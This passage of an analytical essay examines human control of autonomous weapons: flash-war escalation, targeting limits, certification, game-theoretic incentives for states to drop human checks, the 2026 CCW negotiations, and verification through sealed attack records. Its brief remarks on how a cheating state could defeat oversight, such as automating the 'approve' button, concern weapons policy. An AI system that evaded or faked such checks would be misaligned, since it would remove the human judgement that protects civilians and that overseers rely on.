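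One country can slow the exchange without the other's help, because growth depends on the two countries' response rates multiplied together. If one launches two attacks for each one it receives and the other answers only one attack in four, each full exchange is half the size of the last, and the fighting dies out. The restrained country would suffer more hits at first, which may be hard for its leaders to accept.

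After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge. Scharre and Horowitz suggest human circuit breakers for weapons. But no regulator can halt both sides in a war, and a stop command works only if the weapon receives it. A safer design would make weapons stop automatically unless a person renews their permission. If each country's drones had to stop after two rounds of retaliation, the border incident would end after 31 attacks instead of passing 2,000. But an enemy could provoke the drones into using up their permitted retaliation and then launch its main attack.

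The greatest danger is that a fast conventional war could turn nuclear. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that leaders who fear losing quickly might put nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch, or strike first. They also note that one side might gain time by automating, but both could be worse off if both automated.

Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system, was meant to use automation to give leaders more time to decide. If an American attack seemed to have destroyed the leadership, Perimeter would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders could therefore wait when a warning was ambiguous, knowing that someone could still retaliate if they were killed. But the system bypassed the normal layers of command. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it was ever fully in use.

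Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence consists of models and comparisons with markets. The risk would remain without autonomous weapons, because people who act within seconds on software's advice could escalate almost as fast as the software itself. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

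### Judgement before launch

The main reply to the speed objection is that people can exercise judgement before the attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of decisions by the developers who design a weapon, the commanders who set its limits and the operators who guide or stop it. Operators may have the least control. If control does work this way, a weapon that attacks within two seconds can still have passed several unhurried human checks.

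The most useful limits are on the type of target, the area and the duration. Suppose the drone searches 20 square kilometres of the valley for two hours. On a normal day, one farm lorry that resembles a launcher passes through each 10 square kilometres every hour, so the drone encounters four. If its software mistakes one in 20 of these lorries for a launcher, the drone will make an average of one wrongful attack every five flights. If the commander keeps the same software but limits the search to 5 square kilometres and 30 minutes, the average falls to one every 80 flights.

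The smaller search also has less chance of finding a launcher, unless the planners know where to look. Under tight limits, the intelligence staff therefore have to narrow down the location before anyone launches the drone, and a second analyst can check their information.

Another way to make judgements early is to certify a weapon before it is used. Cummings thinks that people should certify the target, and that any weapon that identifies moving targets for itself should first be proven to do so significantly better than people in similar circumstances. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for certification before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know under what conditions a weapon is most likely to fail.

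To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, under conditions like those of real attacks. A major software update could mean starting again. The US directive used to require that testing "ensure" certain standards. Since 2023 it has required that testing "provide sufficient confidence", which CNAS (2023) calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no number of tests can rule out every failure.

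Commanders could also give machines a purpose instead of detailed instructions. Many Western armies already do this with people and call it mission command. The commander explains the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to autonomous systems, because they think meaningful human control assumes too much micromanagement. They accept that machines meet some of mission command's principles only in certain contexts.

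Mission command relies on subordinates who notice when an order no longer makes sense. CNAS gives the example of troops told to defend a border claim without starting a war. In 2021 it judged that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. AI models have improved greatly since then, but one that could explain the order well might still apply it badly in a confusing border incident. The small computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones only had to recognise objects, which is a much simpler task.

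### What planners cannot foresee

Early judgement relies on a prediction, which becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose the commander approves the limited search of the valley on a quiet Monday, but the drone flies on Tuesday, when farmers are driving to market and there are ten times as many lorries. The average rises from one wrongful attack in 80 flights to one in eight, even though the software, area and time limit haven't changed and every reviewer may have done a good job on Monday.

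Planners could have looked up the market day, but they could not have known about a family that fled into the valley an hour after launch, or a launcher crew that had just decided to surrender. Programmers can teach a drone to recognise a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues point out that it would still lack a person's freedom to adapt, or to show mercy when the law does not require it. Enemies will also look for situations that the testers never tried.

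A good rule would require people to reconsider the decision to strike as close to the attack as communications allow. Whenever a drone has a link, it could send a picture and wait for approval, and it could fly home after ten minutes without contact. Requiring it to return would let the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, so commanders would want exceptions for some targets, such as launchers firing at a town. They could limit those exceptions to areas where somebody has checked for civilians within the past hour.

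The war may even end while a weapon is on its way. A drone with fuel for two hours could attack at most two hours after a ceasefire. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* discusses a far worse case, Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone also known as Poseidon. At 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If its operators could not recall it, it could destroy New York a day after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting.

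## Whether competition between states removes the layers

A government that has time for human checks may still drop them because it fears an enemy that has none. Premise 5 is that states will keep their layers even if rivals do not. People who doubt this expect an arms race in which each side drops its checks out of fear of the other. Whether that happens depends on how much a state gains by dropping its checks and how much harm its unchecked weapons do to its own side.

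### Two states and two choices

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop their human checks. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and A's number comes first.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A drops its checks | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. Whatever B does, A does better by dropping its checks, and the same is true for B. So in this prisoner's dilemma both states drop their checks and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both kept them.

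These numbers don't include the damage that unchecked weapons do to the side that owns them. The weapons may shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, or an intruder may take control of them. Suppose any state that drops its checks loses 3 points as a result.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A drops its checks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

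Now A does best by copying B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both states will keep their checks if each is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A should keep its checks if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The game the two states are playing depends on the size of the damage. Below 2 points, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 4 points, it is an assurance game. Above 4 points, A does better by keeping its checks whatever B does, so no treaty is needed.

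Escalation has a different effect, because a flash war hurts both sides. Suppose there is no friendly fire, but both states lose 3 points as soon as either drops its checks. If B keeps its checks, A still gets 6 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping them. If B drops its checks, A gets −3 by keeping and 1 by dropping. This is also an assurance game, but A now does better by keeping its checks only if it is more than 80% confident that B will keep them too. Once B has dropped its checks, the danger of escalation gives A no reason to keep its own, unless dropping them would increase that danger. An officer who wants a government to keep its checks should therefore argue first from friendly fire and then from escalation.

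Nobody has measured how much states gain or lose by dropping human checks, and the answer varies between weapons. A ship may be lost if its gun has to wait for three approvals, so navies will automate such guns whatever their rivals do, with little risk to civilians on the open sea. For a planned strike on a building, the checks cost mostly salaries. The pressure to drop useful checks is greatest for weapons such as drones that hunt mobile launchers, where a minute matters and civilians may be nearby. Competition with foreign rivals gives a government hardly any reason to drop checks on using drones against its own citizens.

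### Signs of a race

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth US combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Two months later, Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials in charge of the project, set deadlines in a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

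The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. This doesn't require removing human approval, since an uncrewed drone can have a pilot on the ground. But flying many drones creates pressure to have each operator supervise several. Flying 10,000 at once takes 10,000 operators if each controls one drone, but 250 if each supervises 40. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine also cites rivals' progress as a reason completely autonomous systems may become necessary.

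Russia appears to have gone further, if investigators are right about the drones in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has more reason than almost any other country to drop its checks, because it is short of soldiers and Russia jams its drones. Its operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a news report. But Ukrainian manufacturers expect people to keep deciding on strikes, even when reconnaissance drones fly without an operator. Their forecast is some evidence that a country can fight for its survival without giving up human decisions about strikes, though it isn't a military rule.

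Much less is public about China. Its military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing, but nobody can tell from a parade how many people must approve an attack. The Communist Party keeps control of the army partly through political officers who share authority with commanders, so it would probably not want weapons that bypass them. An American planner can only guess whether China has kept its checks. In an assurance game, that uncertainty alone can lead both sides to drop them.

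The history of submarine warfare gives some support to the pessimists. In 1936 the main naval powers reaffirmed a rule that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Obeying it slowed submarines and exposed them to attack. Germany abandoned the rule within months of going to war in 1939, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

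Anti-personnel landmines are the simplest autonomous weapon, and a 1997 treaty bans them. In 2025 five democracies, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined and did not observe the ban. More than 150 other states have stayed in the treaty, but few of them border Russia.

### What holds states back

Armed forces have a selfish reason for restraint, since commanders do not want drones that attack friendly troops. In an October 19 letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which ones to buy in large numbers.

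How much this protects civilians depends on what the Pentagon counts. Suppose one drone destroys 40 launchers and two farm lorries in tests, and a rival model destroys 50 launchers and 15 lorries. If evaluators count only launchers, the rival wins even though it is more dangerous to civilians. Evaluators will notice attacks on American vehicles, but they may miss attacks on farmers in a distant valley unless somebody goes there to check.

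Public opinion is another possible restraint. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

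People in all nine countries rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but its average was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and the researchers think an offensive one would have met more opposition.

The most worrying result for premise 5 is that people who see AI as risky supported its military use slightly more than others did, although the researchers expected them to oppose it. After adjustment for other attitudes, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.1 points more support. Perhaps people who consider AI powerful and dangerous don't want their own country to be without it when rivals have it, but the survey can't confirm this. If this explanation is right, warnings about autonomous weapons could increase public support for building them.

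The survey did not cover Russia, Ukraine or Israel, and it took place before the war with Iran. A mild preference for human control also doesn't oblige a government to do anything, least of all in China, where nobody can vote the government out. Public opinion would probably matter most in a democracy after a scandal, when voters have a reason to care.

### What a promise is worth

One way an agreement can change the game is by penalising a state that drops its checks, for example through sanctions. A penalty of 3 points would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game, just as 3 points of friendly fire would.

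A promise without a penalty does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both states still gain by breaking it. In an assurance game, each state wants to keep its checks if the other does, but the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even there a promise can tell the other state little. Suppose state B has already decided to drop its checks. It gets a payoff of 5 if state A keeps its own and only 1 if A drops them. B therefore wants A to believe its promise whether or not B means it, so A learns little from the promise.

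Rival states also face this choice repeatedly, so each can threaten to drop its checks if it catches the other cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains 2 points a year until the other side finds out and then loses 2 points a year. If discovery takes a few weeks, cheating leaves any government that plans to stay in power for long worse off, but if it takes ten years, most governments would be out of office before the losses began.

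An agreement also has to specify what states are promising to keep. The CCW talks have spent most of their time on this.

### The September text

The expert group that drafts rules under the CCW met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would have required states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to reduce automation bias as far as possible. It would also have barred weapons from changing their mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning during the operation.

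The experts adopted their final text by consensus in early September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to that account, the two delegations removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

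If that requirement had applied to each target, the drone over the wooded valley would have had to send back a picture and wait for a person's answer, so it could not have attacked autonomously. The requirement would have had less effect on the use of long target lists, because a 20-second glance might have counted as a review. Neither the US State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions about the changes.

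The final text still requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch notes that the text no longer covers design and development, and that it refers only to the law of war, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The narrower reference matters for domestic misuse, because human rights law, not the law of war, applies when police drones fire on a peaceful demonstration.

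Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. France was more positive and listed subjects that experts still had to work on, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

*Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out the United States' three main arguments against new rules: existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does, and a fixed standard of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against adversaries that face no such limits. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

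The argument about adversaries restates the doubt about premise 5 in diplomatic terms. It is a good argument against limits that only the United States would observe, but a weaker one against a treaty, which would also limit the adversaries unless they cheat or refuse to join. So the argument depends largely on whether anyone could detect cheating.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. Well-tested weapons may do so, but that is no reason to oppose a rule against badly tested ones. India warned against stigmatising the technology and pointed out that states "inhabit different security realities", a fair point from a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

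The treaty's supporters think that general law leaves too much to each government. Austria said that many different national interpretations could undermine the law itself. Supporters also worry about who else will get the weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Criminal gangs have no equivalent of American military procedures, so an American general who trusts those procedures has reason to share this worry.

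ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what their weapon will strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, as well as limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. A ban on targeting people would protect the farmer with a tool over one shoulder better than any rule about supervision, because no autonomous drone could legally hunt for people, though the farmer's lorry would still be at risk.

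None of these proposals would by itself preserve several layers. The December draft required a responsible chain of command and an assessment of legal obligations "by a human". One person could satisfy that, so a state could join a strong treaty and fully comply with it while keeping only a single overworked reviewer.

### The November conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide what to do with the experts' text. By September, 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, and by November about 100 countries did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the consensus rule allowed any one party to block a decision.

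Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year, according to РБК-Україна, citing The Guardian. The United States suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians were stalling deliberately, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. It also lists France, Germany and Britain among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. This may oversimplify the position of France, which had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. If China still wants to ban only weapons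 that nobody can switch off, its support is less significant than it appears.

According to Yeni Şafak, the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. No state has any new obligation until the experts finish, and perhaps not even then.

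Supporters of a treaty could proceed without consensus. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. South Africa and South Korea warned that this would split the effort. The states with the most advanced weapons could also decline to join. A treaty without them might still influence what their allies and suppliers do, but it would give American planners no assurance about what China would do.

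### What Trump and Xi said

While diplomats argued in Geneva, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) points out that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

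Even a written agreement between the United States and China to keep humans involved in lethal decisions would not settle much, because a person who launches a drone and then leaves has been involved in the decision. The two countries reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was easier to accept because neither government wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

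Aumann's difficulty applies here, since each leader benefits if the other believes he will show restraint. The public statements still have some value, because Chinese and American officers who want to keep human checks can now quote their own leaders, and experts can work on defining what the statements mean. But the record of voluntary pledges is discouraging. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed a plan for responsible military AI in 2024, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next agreement in the series.

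### Checking a rival's software

Arms-control inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but such photographs cannot show whether a human can veto a drone's attacks. Even taking the drone apart would show only whether it needed an operator's approval at the time of the inspection, because an update that takes minutes could later let it attack by itself.

Under the experts' text, a drone with an unused autonomous mode still counts as autonomous, but the mode may not be installed when inspectors examine the drone. Governments also have good reason to hide their software, because an enemy who can read it can learn how to deceive it. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey insists that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

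States could still verify some things after an attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records. Each time a weapon attacked, its control system would store the video, the time and the operator's command. It would then calculate from that record a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The government would keep the record secret and deposit only the code with an international body. If someone alleged an illegal attack, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack and check it against the code.

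Random checks could supplement this. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without human approval. Inspectors who examine 20 records at random have nearly a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 50. With 60 records, the chance is about 96%. This assumes that the state has deposited a code for every attack, but a government that plans to cheat would leave out the worst ones. It could also program a computer to press "approve". And no record can prove that the person who pressed the button looked at the picture first, let alone that three people judged it independently.

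During a war, no government is likely to let foreigners examine its targeting records. Sealed records would therefore be most useful afterwards, in an investigation or a trial. The prospect of either might deter an officer who expects to lose, but it doesn't assure a rival that the checks are still in place during the first month of fighting, when the pressure to drop them is greatest.

States could take less ambitious measures now. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. Two rivals could also notify each other of large drone exercises, or agree to keep armed autonomous drones a certain distance from a shared border and monitor each other's compliance by radar. These measures would not prove that a rival has kept its checks, but they could still be enough for a government that only needs to be 50% confident that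 it has.

States could also make the checks slow to remove. If a drone's arming circuit physically needed a signal from an operator, no software update could bypass that requirement, and technicians would have to open every drone to remove it. At half an hour each, 10,000 drones would take 100 technicians more than six working days. A rival whose inspectors had access to the depots would then have days of warning, instead of the minutes a software update might take.
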